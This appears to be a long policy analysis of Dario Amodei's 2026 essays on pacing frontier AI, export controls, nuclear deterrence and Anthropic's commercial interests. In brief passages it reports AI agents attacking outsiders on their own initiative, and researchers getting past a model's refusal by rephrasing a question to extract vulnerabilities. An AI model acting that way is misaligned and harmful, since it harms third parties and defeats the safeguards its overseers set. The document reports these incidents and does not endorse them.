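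The newspaper objects that nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement the way satellites could count missiles. From outside, a datacenter where a model is training its successor looks the same as one where a model is answering ordinary questions. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because the parties couldn't detect them from a distance. Amodei concedes that companies might get around limits on what goes into training. Governments could still count chips more easily than they could measure self-improvement, although a cap on chips would gradually become less effective as training became more efficient.

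China would also have to want an agreement. The New Indian Express cites a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which models the race as a game between two players. Their choices depend on four things: the gap between them, the advantage of winning, the cost of losing control, and their uncertainty about whether the prize exists. The game has four outcomes:

- Both players pause.
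- Both race.
- Both would rather pause, but each fears that the other will cheat.
- The leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it.

Amodei fears the last outcome and wants to prevent it with export controls. In the model, however, that outcome ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when it has fewer chips. Controls could still slow the sprint, as the table above shows, so they protect the leader even if they don't persuade the laggard. Persuasion would depend more on evidence, such as incident data shared with Beijing. The newspaper counts three paragraphs on chips in Amodei's essay and one sentence on sharing that data.

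Controls may also make Beijing less willing to talk. The Standard's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* reported that the state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for curbing China's AI through technological barriers. Bauschard adds that an overwhelming American lead might make China think it had little time left to act. He cites an FP Analytics report, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the advantage became durable. America could offer to relax its controls in exchange for a Chinese slowdown, but Amodei wants talks while "holding the line" on controls.

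The American and Chinese governments did begin some talks. Before a September meeting, with Bessent leading the American side, the Center for American Progress urged them to discuss both the loss of control over AI and how to moderate its pace. Donald Trump then hosted Xi Jinping, and on 25 September the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. Amodei applauded the channel, which might stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack but doesn't limit how fast either side builds AI.

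### The responses

Sam Altman replied the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (Financial Express, *‘We must slow the pace’*, 2026). He said OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right". *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support. Mark Zuckerberg disagreed. ETV Bharat reported that he implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns.

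Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* cautions that neither Altman nor Musk fully endorsed the plan. Altman promised to admit evaluators, but his post set no limit on progress. In late October, thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that OpenAI had stopped supporting export controls. If so, Altman backs a slowdown but not the export controls that Amodei thinks make one feasible.

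Trump rejected the idea of slowing down, saying that America was ahead and that "whoever wins AI wins". Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreed with him. Amodei's rule that democracies may slow only by the length of their lead is meant to keep a slowdown from putting China ahead. But estimates of that lead differ by a factor of two, so a government that trusted the higher one could slow down by more than its actual lead.

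Altman and Amodei warned the UN Security Council on 23 September that AI could be a risk to all, the Associated Press reported.

In his November sequel, Amodei still called a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first. He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also said a leading company can pull others towards safer practices, but admitted that being ahead "accelerates the field". thezvi replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's racing encourages others to race too. The same may be true of countries. If so, a larger American lead would give democracies more time but would also give China more reason to hurry.

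### A change of mind or a contradiction

Amodei may have changed his position in response to evidence. In January, agents that attacked outsiders on their own initiative were largely a prediction, but by September several companies had reported such incidents. He had already described a lead as a buffer, so he didn't invent the idea to excuse a reversal. His support for the July letter suggests that he changed his mind gradually.

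The New Indian Express instead sees an unresolved tension, because Amodei asks America to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. America could do both if China slowed even more. But in January he objected that authoritarian countries would keep going and that nobody could enforce an agreement. The events of the summer gave him a stronger reason to want a slowdown, but they resolved neither problem.

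Both readings are partly right. A slowdown of a few months fits within the present lead and is consistent with what he wrote in January. A slowdown of a year or two is consistent with it only if chip shortages or an agreement also slow China, and he has not shown that tighter controls would slow China enough or that China would agree.

His rule also sets the amount of caution by the size of the lead rather than by the danger. If a Chinese company caught up, American companies could not slow down at all, even if their newest models were the most dangerous yet. That makes sense if a Chinese victory would be worse than an American accident. But if hurrying would probably produce AI that nobody controls, as Tegmark argued in 2024, it would matter little which country built it first.

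## How far the statements go towards disarming rivals

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that China would be able to "militarily dominate democracies" if it led in AI and kept control of it. Bauschard calls this an "incomplete link chain", a debaters' term for an argument that skips the steps between its cause and its effect. He asks whether the advantage works outside a benchmark, whether it can defeat countermeasures, whether a country can deploy it at scale and how long it would last. His example of a lead that would matter is a Chinese system that attacks American weapons and infrastructure in ways American systems can't detect, counter or recover from.

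His questions apply equally to an American lead. The power that a lead might give over a rival can be divided into five steps:

1. A general lead: one side has better AI, whatever it does with it.
2. Military superiority: the leader can win most fights.
3. Power to contain or compel: the leader can stop a rival from expanding, or make it change its behaviour.
4. Power to disable particular systems, such as a radar network, a satellite or a submarine.
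5. A disarming first strike: the leader can remove the rival's ability to retaliate.

A country can reach one step without the next, or skip a step. The United States had military superiority in Afghanistan for twenty years but could not compel the Taliban, who returned to power in 2021. In February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems across Europe, on a network that Ukraine's army used. The army switched to other links and kept fighting, so Russia had disabled a system without gaining superiority.

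### Where each statement stands

The table gives the strongest claim in each of the main statements, first about what democracies could do to their rivals and then about what autocracies could do to democracies.

| Statement | Power for democracies | Power feared from autocracies | How firmly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, July 2024 | General lead: their vision "must prevail" | Disable systems, loosely: "next-generation cyberweapons" | A flat prediction, with no targets |
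| Amodei, October 2024 | Contain or compel: superiority as "the stick" | Compel: conquest or sabotage | A "current guess" at a strategy |
| Amodei and Pottinger, January 2025 | Superiority: "extend American military pre-eminence" | General lead: a strategic advantage for whoever is first | "Could" |
| Amodei, late January 2025 | General lead: "commanding and long-lasting" | Superiority: "military dominance" | "Might" |
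| Anthropic, March 2025 | General lead: "dominant over China" | No specific military claim | A hope |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | General lead: "American-led AI" should prevail | Disable systems: harm through DeepSeek's models in infrastructure | A risk, if foreigners install the models |
| Chhabra, December 2025 | General lead: chips as the most "controllable" factor | General lead: China closes the gap | Firm about chips |
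| Amodei, January 2026 | Contain or compel: "contain them" | Disable systems: "detect and strike nuclear submarines" | Firm on containment, only "possible" on submarines |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Contain: an "overwhelming" AI advantage deters aggression | General lead: China catches up | Depends on good policy |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Contain or compel: "contain and outcompete" | Superiority: Marines against "medieval swordsmen" | "Could be" |
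| Amodei, September 2026 | General lead: "the United States' lead in AI" | Superiority: "militarily dominate democracies" | Firm, if China controls its AI |
| Amodei, November 2026 | General lead: stay ahead of authoritarian states | General lead: they build AI first | Firm |

None of the statements goes as far as a disarming strike. The power to disable systems appears only as something an autocracy might use against democracies. The comparison with Marines is the only claim that doesn't specify an attacker, because Amodei wrote about any nation with powerful AI facing one without it.

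Amodei also makes his stronger claims less confidently. He wrote that a China that leads in AI "will be in a position to" dominate democracies, but said only that AI might find submarines. Near the start of the January essay, he warned that "nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood".

No company head in the table says that democracies could or should disarm a rival. Amodei came closest, in two phrases from January 2026. He wanted intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", which might include sabotaging computers, but he didn't mention weapons. He also thought a dominant coalition could limit autocracies' "AI totalitarian abuses". To limit what the Chinese police do with Chinese cameras, a coalition would have to withhold chips, strike a bargain or break into the system. Of these, he argued at length only for withholding chips.

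A coalition could also bring down a rival government without disarming the country. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* interprets the entente proposed in 2024 as a plan to do this by defeating censorship. That would be an extreme form of compulsion, but the new government would keep the country's nuclear weapons.

### What a disarming strike needs

A disarming strike has to eliminate almost every weapon, which is hard even with very reliable methods. If a country has 100 nuclear weapons and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of disabling each one, independently of the others, the chance of disabling them all is about 37 percent (0.99^100). If the chance for each weapon is 95 percent, the chance of disabling them all falls to about 0.6 percent.

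| Chance of disabling each weapon | All of 20 | All of 100 | All of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 36 percent | 0.6 percent | Practically zero |
| 99 percent | 82 percent | 37 percent | 0.2 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 98 percent | 90 percent | 55 percent |
| 99.99 percent | 99.8 percent | 99 percent | 94 percent |

Missile defence would improve these odds because it gives the attacker a second chance to stop each weapon. If the strike disables 95 percent of the weapons and defences stop 90 percent of the rest, each weapon has a 0.5 percent chance of getting through. The chance that none of the 100 gets through is then 61 percent, about a hundred times higher than without defences. But the attacker would still run a 39 percent risk of losing at least one city.

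The attacks must also be almost simultaneous. If an attacker sank submarines one by one as it found them, the first sinking would alert the rest of the fleet. The attacker would have to track every submarine at once without the rival noticing, then strike them and the land-based missiles at the same time. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to travel between continents, so a government whose warning satellites still worked could launch its own missiles before the attacker's landed.

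Finally, the attacker has to be confident before it starts, because a failed attempt invites the retaliation it was meant to prevent. If its planners think there is a 70 percent chance that their methods disable each weapon 99 percent of the time, and a 30 percent chance that the true figure is 95 percent, their chance of disabling all 100 weapons is 26 percent. It would be 37 percent if they were certain of the 99 percent figure. If their intelligence has missed a single launcher, the chance of complete success is zero.

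### One failure that stops every weapon

The multiplication assumes that the weapons succeed or fail independently, but they may share a weakness. Suppose all 100 can fire only on an order sent through one command network, and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of disabling it. There is then a 90 percent chance that no weapon fires, and having a thousand weapons wouldn't change that. The network is a much more promising target for a leader in AI than 100 separate hiding places, particularly if it runs on software.

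States keep backups for this reason. The United States has aircraft that can pass launch orders to submarines and missile silos. Each British prime minister writes letters by hand telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on the order to fire even if its leaders were dead. If an attacker has a 90 percent chance of silencing each of five separate channels, its chance of silencing all five is 59 percent, and with ten channels it falls to 35 percent. But each additional person or machine that can start a launch could also start one by mistake.

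A shared weakness also makes failure worse for the attacker. If the attacker has a separate 95 percent chance of disabling each of 100 weapons, about five survive on average, and at least one almost always does. If all 100 share a single flaw and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of exploiting it, usually none survive, but one time in twenty they all do. A government might fear that one-in-twenty chance more than the near-certainty of a few survivors. Disabling a network may also only delay retaliation, because the weapons are still there when crews restore it.

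### From any computer to every weapon

Amodei's claim that AI could probably compromise any computer system was about surveillance. To disarm a state, an attacker would need much more:

1. Its AI must reach the computers that control nuclear weapons, including those with no outside connection.
2. Access must give it control of the weapons or reveal where they are. Reading an admiral's messages may not locate a submarine, because submarines on patrol mostly listen and rarely transmit.
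3. The attack must also stop crews and backup systems that can act without the network.
4. It must stay hidden until every part is ready. A routine software update or a replaced machine could remove the attacker's access.
5. Its effects must last until the attacker has destroyed the weapons or the rival has given in.
6. The attacker must know in advance that all of this will work.

An attacker that managed only the first two might disable a particular system, as the Russian hackers did in 2022. Stopping every backup and knowing beforehand that the attack would work are probably the hardest, because the attacker can't learn from any computer what a submarine commander with a handwritten letter will do.

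### The same reasoning from Beijing

If an autocracy's AI could defeat deterrence, for example by finding submarines, so could a democracy's. In his January essay, Amodei suggests that a competent official's report on a country of geniuses might call it "the single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century". An adviser in Beijing would have more reason to write that than one in Washington, since American companies have the best AI.

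An American lead should, however, worry China more than a Chinese lead of the same size should worry the United States, because an attacker with equally good methods would find China's nuclear force easier to eliminate. On most public estimates, China had about 600 nuclear warheads and six missile submarines in 2025, while the United States had about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile and 14 such submarines. Both countries have fewer separate targets than warheads, because several warheads can share one missile or submarine. China can offset its disadvantage by building more silos, moving its launchers around and hiding them better, and it has been enlarging its arsenal.

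Amodei might answer that democracies would not use such a power to conquer anyone. Elections and courts restrain governments, but a military planner in Beijing has to consider what an American president could do in ten years as well as what today's president intends. Amodei's own case for preventing a Chinese lead similarly rests on what the Chinese government could do with one, whatever it intends now.

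On another question, he has attributed the same reasoning to Beijing and Washington, telling ChinaTalk that it would "completely rationally make sense" for two evenly matched countries to keep pushing AI forward. He did not extend this to a country that has fallen behind and fears for its deterrent. Such a country might sabotage the leader, build more warheads, keep its missiles ready to launch at the first warning, or let more officers fire without orders. The last two would make the country harder to disarm but more likely to start a war by accident.

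A rival could do any of this without knowing that its deterrent has failed. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, considers whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race itself. The two are hard to separate here, because neither side in a race can see clearly what the other's AI can do. The contributors also consider whether AGI would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive power in more hands. In the second case, weaker states would gain new ways to retaliate and would be harder for the leader to disarm.

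There is little evidence of how Beijing reasons. The part of the Global Times article that Alberto quotes is a complaint about exclusion from a technology, not about a first strike, and a newspaper's complaint is weak evidence of what military planners fear.

Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, argues in a letter to the Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, that Beijing is unlikely to negotiate after Amodei has called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". Falcucci would rather stress what both sides stand to lose, as in the SALT talks. The study Falcucci cites found that describing adversaries negatively makes the public less willing to cooperate with them, but it didn't test political leaders.

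The SALT comparison is also relevant to disarmament, because the first round of talks produced a 1972 treaty that strictly limited missile defences so that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could hope to escape retaliation. China would have little reason to accept Amodei's speed limit on self-improving AI if the limit froze an American lead and left America free to use that lead against Chinese submarines.

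### Do the statements imply more than they say?

The case that the statements go as far as disarming rivals starts from Amodei's aims. He wants autocracies to stop competing with democracies, and democracies to limit how those governments repress their own people. A nuclear-armed government that thinks its survival is at stake can refuse both, however many drones the coalition of democracies has. The coalition would then have to accept the refusal or find a way around the weapons. If its lead kept growing, it might gain a way around them without anyone having planned it, because the AI that helps a navy protect its ships from submarines also helps it hunt a rival's nuclear-armed submarines. Amodei's comparisons, with mice and with medieval swordsmen, describe opponents who can't retaliate at all.

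Tegmark writes in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that Amodei and RAND call the strategy an entente, but others privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China". Amodei has said he doesn't think crushing adversaries would work. Tegmark's claim is hearsay about unnamed people, but it suggests that some supporters of an AI lead want more from it than Amodei has asked for in public.

The stronger reading is that Amodei does not intend to disarm rivals. When he doubts the nuclear deterrent, he is worried about the democracies' own, and he proposes making it more secure. His June 2026 plan to contain regimes that never join the coalition would be unnecessary if he expected to disarm China. Agreements like SALT make sense only between states that can still hurt each other. The policies he argues for also don't depend on disarming rivals, since preventing a Chinese military advantage would be reason enough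 to withhold chips.

But his intentions don't determine what a coalition would do with a large lead. He didn't promise in either the January or the June essay that democracies would leave China's deterrent intact or refrain from using AI to track its submarines. Beijing would find such a promise hard to verify. Still, if containment is the aim, democracies would give up little by making it, and Chinese planners would have one less reason to assume the worst.

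## How commercial interest bears on the statements

Amodei and Altman run companies that would profit from much of what they recommend. A claim can be true even if the speaker profits from it, though some critics treat the profit as reason enough to dismiss the case for a democratic lead. Readers can better judge how much the interest matters by asking whether the speaker gains if people believe the claim, whether the claim rests on the speaker's word or on reasons that others can check, and whether the speaker would make it with nothing to gain.

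### Testimony and argument

When a claim rests on someone's word, its weight depends on how much likelier that person is to make it if it is true than if it is false. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 30 percent chance of being true and then hears someone assert it. With invented figures for three kinds of speaker, Bayes' rule gives these results:

| Speaker | Would say it if true | Would say it if false | Reader's belief afterwards |
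|---|---|---|---|
| Independent expert | 80 percent | 20 percent | 63 percent |
| Executive who profits from the claim | 95 percent | 80 percent | 34 percent |
| Executive who loses money by it | 40 percent | 2 percent | 90 percent |

An executive's commercial interest in a claim makes their testimony weak evidence for it, but doesn't make that testimony evidence against it. A reader who thought the claim 30 percent likely before hearing the executive has little reason to raise that estimate and no reason to lower it.

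An argument depends less on the speaker's credibility than a claim readers can't check. When Amodei argued that DeepSeek's low training cost fit the existing trend, he gave an estimate of how fast efficiency improves, which anyone can compare with other models. But he also used the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a figure that came from his own company. Most of the statements similarly combine arguments readers can check with claims that rest on the speaker's word.

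Outsiders can check much of the case for a lead. Government institutes have measured how far Chinese models trail American ones, and analysts can estimate how many chips Huawei makes. Outsiders have much more trouble checking how much AI speeds up research inside Anthropic, because parts of METR's report are redacted. The claim that a lead reinforces itself, one of the most important in the argument, therefore relies most on the word of an interested party.

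Commercial interest also affects which arguments people make. For example, OpenAI's 2025 list of China's strategic advantages included two sets of rules that OpenAI wanted changed. Checking every item on such a list would not show a reader what the company had left out.

It is harder to establish whether a speaker would say the same thing without a commercial interest, though changes of position give some indication. In May 2023 Altman told the Senate that a new agency should license the most powerful models. Two years later, with OpenAI much larger, he told senators that making companies get approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous". He may have changed his mind because Chinese competition had grown, but the change also suited his company.

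Amodei has supported chip controls consistently since at least January 2025, but this is weaker evidence of independence from commercial interest than it seems, because the controls have suited Anthropic throughout. More importantly, the Biden administration restricted chip sales in October 2022, five months before Anthropic released Claude to the public, so the company didn't invent the argument for controls to protect its product, though it may have amplified it.

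### The money at stake

Anthropic filed for an initial public offering on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. It sold them at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 and closed that day at $97.17, as Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reported. At the offer price, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting employees' options and similar claims, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

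Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025 (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). But The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. To pay for it, Anthropic needs to grow a great deal more, which is easier if investors and governments believe that powerful AI is near and will matter enormously.

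Amodei's personal fortune may motivate him less than these figures suggest, since he and his co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. He would still care about the company's success and his own influence.

Anthropic's founders have limited what outside shareholders can demand of them. They hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. This protects Amodei from investors who might want him to abandon a principle that costs the company money, but he still has his own interest in the company's success. thezvi adds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

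On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe, and not to give in to business or political pressure (message printed in Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). thezvi found less resolve in the share filing. On his reading, Anthropic would not slow down alone, its core plan is to have AI improve itself, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

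Where the two documents differ, the filing probably deserves more weight, because investors can sue a company that misleads them in a filing. Fear of such lawsuits also makes companies list every risk they can think of. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, says long lists are common. Anthropic's warning to investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than it would be in a document that lawyers hadn't shaped.

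OpenAI has not yet listed its shares. Altman considered September an "ill-advised moment to go public", Garfinkle (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*. In November OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company would be ready to list in 2027 and that its annualised revenue had grown 70 percent in the third quarter, according to Perez in *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027*.

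Both companies also spend money on politics. OpenAI's federal lobbying spending rose from $1.76 million in 2024 to about $3 million in 2025, and Anthropic's rose from $720,000 to about the same amount. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a campaign group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. Brockman and his wife had already given $25 million to Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes most state regulation of AI. This spending doesn't show whether the companies' leaders are sincere, because a company that truly feared a Chinese lead would also lobby.

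### What each request is worth

The companies' main requests would affect their own businesses in different ways:

| Request | Mainly from | What the company gains | What it risks or gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Anthropic | Weaker Chinese competitors and less competition for scarce chips | Good relations with Nvidia, its supplier and shareholder |
| Compulsory testing | Anthropic | Higher costs for less careful rivals, and more trust from customers | Delays, or a government veto, for its own models |
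| Federal override of state laws | OpenAI, Google | One set of rules, possibly lighter | Congress might write a stricter rule |
| Copyright: training as fair use | OpenAI, Google | No licence fees, and fewer lawsuits | A barrier that keeps out poorer rivals |
| Electricity | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Cheaper datacenters, built sooner | Little, though rivals gain as well |
| Government purchasing | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Revenue and a public endorsement | Independence from a customer that can punish it |

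The commercial interest is clearest for electricity, where the companies would save a great deal and give up almost nothing. It is less clear for copyright. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books, which was less than a tenth of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 but far more than most startups could afford. A company that mainly wanted to keep newcomers out might prefer expensive licences to free use, so OpenAI's request is more consistent with wanting to save money than with wanting to block competitors.

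Chip controls would also benefit Anthropic more directly than by weakening China, since chips that Nvidia can't sell there are available to American buyers. In late 2025, Anthropic supported the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have required chip makers to offer their products to American customers before exporting them to China. The bill might have served national security, but it would also have given Anthropic priority over Chinese buyers.

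### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they protect established firms.

The charge can hold even if everyone involved is sincere, because safety rules would still leave the big companies with fewer rivals. The cost of complying hardly varies with a company's size. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.03 percent of its revenue on them, while a company with revenue of $100 million would spend 20 percent. The rules especially threaten open-weight models, since a developer can't recall a model after people have downloaded it. Those models are among Anthropic's cheapest competitors, and many are Chinese. Officials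 know less about frontier AI than the companies do, so they are likely to adopt the companies' tests and definitions of danger. Once a company has tied the rules it favors to the contest with China, a politician who opposes them looks careless about national security.

Amodei replied to Sacks that same month, saying that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that it had supported the exemption in California's law on frontier models to protect them. He said Anthropic had also proposed an early version of the exemption. The law, which Anthropic had backed, exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main duties. New York later adopted the same threshold.

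This largely answers the complaint about small companies, at least under those laws, but it is a weaker answer for open-weight developers that belong to large companies, such as Meta or Alibaba. A threshold based on computing power, like the one in Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, could still apply to a well-funded startup with little revenue unless the law exempted small firms separately.

OpenAI and Google wanted testing to remain voluntary, and Brockman was funding opponents of safety rules. If such rules protected big AI companies as a group, one would expect those companies to support them. But a rule can still help one large company against another. Anthropic already publishes its safety procedures and admits outside evaluators, so requiring both would burden it less than it would burden a rival that does neither.

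A careful company benefits when its own practice becomes law, but the law may still be a good one. A ban on lead paint, for example, helps manufacturers that have already stopped using lead, and it is still a good rule if lead is poisonous. Whether Anthropic's proposals amount to regulatory capture therefore depends mostly on whether the dangers are real. On hacking, the main evidence comes from the British government's AI Security Institute, which sells no models, so readers don't have to rely on Anthropic's claims.

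The details of a law would be better evidence of regulatory capture than its supporters' motives. For example, if a law let AI companies choose and pay the private organisations that test their models, they might favour lenient ones, as banks did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis.

Regulatory capture can also mean weaker rules. In March 2025, OpenAI proposed exempting companies from state laws if they volunteered for federal tests, and it used the argument about China to justify this. That proposal fits the charge of capture better than Anthropic's requests do.

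### The Pentagon contracts and the dispute of 2026

Companies that tell a government its armed forces need frontier AI, and then supply it, gain if the government believes them. In June 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million. Google, xAI and Anthropic received contracts with the same ceiling in July. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's contract. In August OpenAI and Anthropic offered civilian agencies a year's use of their products for $1, which suggests that they valued gaining government customers more than immediate revenue.

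Anthropic then lost this customer over two conditions. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic would not allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, designated the company a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. The courts have since disagreed about them:

- In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation and blocked Trump's government-wide ban. She found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).
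- On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority blamed Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy, and didn't think the law required hostile intent.
- On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed this on 18 November, as Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to a rehearing.

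Reuters reports that Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Anthropic also has an interest in this claim because it is suing, and no court has confirmed the figure. The $200 million contract equals only 0.6 percent of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so any loss in the billions must come mainly from other customers, plausibly including contractors. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that contractors who rely on Anthropic's models for federal work face legal risk and disruption. According to Fortune, the Pentagon said in June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off those models, though it had its own reasons to show that it could manage without Anthropic.

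The dispute also brought Anthropic some benefits. Claude rose to the top of Apple's free app chart within days, and customers who distrust the administration had a new reason to choose it. Revenue then grew enormously, but businesses were buying Claude to write software, and sales might have grown even faster without the designation. When Amodei refused, months before a planned share sale, he could hardly have counted on the company coming out ahead.

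A company that only wanted defence business could have reached an agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI did so within hours of Trump's order, while saying that it kept similar limits. The dispute is therefore good evidence that Amodei means what he says about surveillance and autonomous weapons. It also counts against the theory that he talks about China to win military contracts, though it isn't evidence that he is right about China.

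### When warnings become expensive

Telling a government that AI is like a weapon can be good advertising, because it suggests that the product is powerful. In 2024 and 2025 such warnings did the companies little harm, but by mid-2026 officials were acting on them, sometimes against Anthropic.

In June the government put export controls on Anthropic's own models. Fortune reported that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had got the newly released Claude Fable to reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, then taken the result to the White House. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on two models at the end of the month, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*. Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, reported that in November a think tank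 aligned with Trump used Anthropic's statements about the dangers of frontier AI to argue against rehearing Anthropic's case.

Anthropic's share filing lists its public positions as a business risk. Newsbeast reports that the filing mentions investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government purchasing, and visa decisions that could affect its staff. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, also counts nationalisation among the political risks. A company that compares its product to nuclear weapons gives the state a reason to take control of it. Amodei kept making the comparison after these risks became visible, so his later warnings are better evidence of his beliefs than his earlier ones.

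### Chinese customers and Gulf investors

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies more than half owned by Chinese entities, even those based outside China. An executive put the lost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Annual sales were running at about $5 billion at the time, so this was a real but bearable loss of a few percent of revenue.

Anthropic also gained from its decision to stop selling to China. It had been asking Washington to stop others from selling there, and would have looked hypocritical if it had continued. Having fewer Chinese accounts meant fewer opportunities for distillation. The decision is consistent with Amodei's argument, but a company that didn't believe the argument might have made the same choice for commercial reasons.

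Investment from the Persian Gulf was a harder test of Amodei's position. In a July 2025 memo that later leaked, he told staff that Anthropic would seek money from the region, although this would probably enrich dictators. He wrote that it was difficult to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic that September.

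Dario Amodei distinguished between taking money from autocratic governments and building large datacenters in their countries, because an investor with a small stake doesn't control the technology. That fits his argument about who controls powerful AI. But he also wrote that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without the capital. He gave up a few percent of revenue to keep Claude from Chinese companies, yet he accepted autocrats' money when he thought refusing it might cause Anthropic to lose its position.

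Amodei sacrificed least when he included AI companies among the possible abusers of AI in his January 2026 essay. The passage makes him look candid and gave no competitor an advantage. Giving up some control over Anthropic to make the same point would have been a greater sacrifice, but the company went public with its seven founders holding a majority of the votes.

### Nvidia on the other side

On 20 January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Amodei told Bloomberg that selling advanced chips to China would be a big mistake. He called the idea "crazy" and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, a comparison he repeated in his essay six days later. He was criticising Nvidia, a supplier that had agreed two months earlier to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

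He said in the same interview that he had almost never lost a contract to a Chinese model. If so, Anthropic had little to gain at that point from weakening its Chinese competitors, though the remark also makes Claude look good.

Nvidia has at least as direct an interest in the opposite conclusion. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the Chinese market for AI chips at about $50 billion a year. In 2025 he called the export controls a failure, and he gives three main reasons for selling to China:

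1. The controls help Chinese chip makers. Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent, and that local companies had filled the gap.
2. About half the world's AI researchers are Chinese. If they build on American chips and software, other countries will too, and America will set the standard.
3. China's armed forces wouldn't rely on American chips, because Washington could cut off the supply.

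The lost market share is easy to check, but it shows that the controls hurt Nvidia, not that they failed to slow Chinese AI. The argument about standards is reasonable if AI is an ordinary industry, which Amodei denies. Huang's claim about the military is weaker. Reuters found in 2024 that Chinese military bodies had bought small numbers of Nvidia's restricted chips. Nvidia dismissed Anthropic's accounts of chip smuggling in 2025 as "tall tales", but that December American prosecutors announced charges over a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

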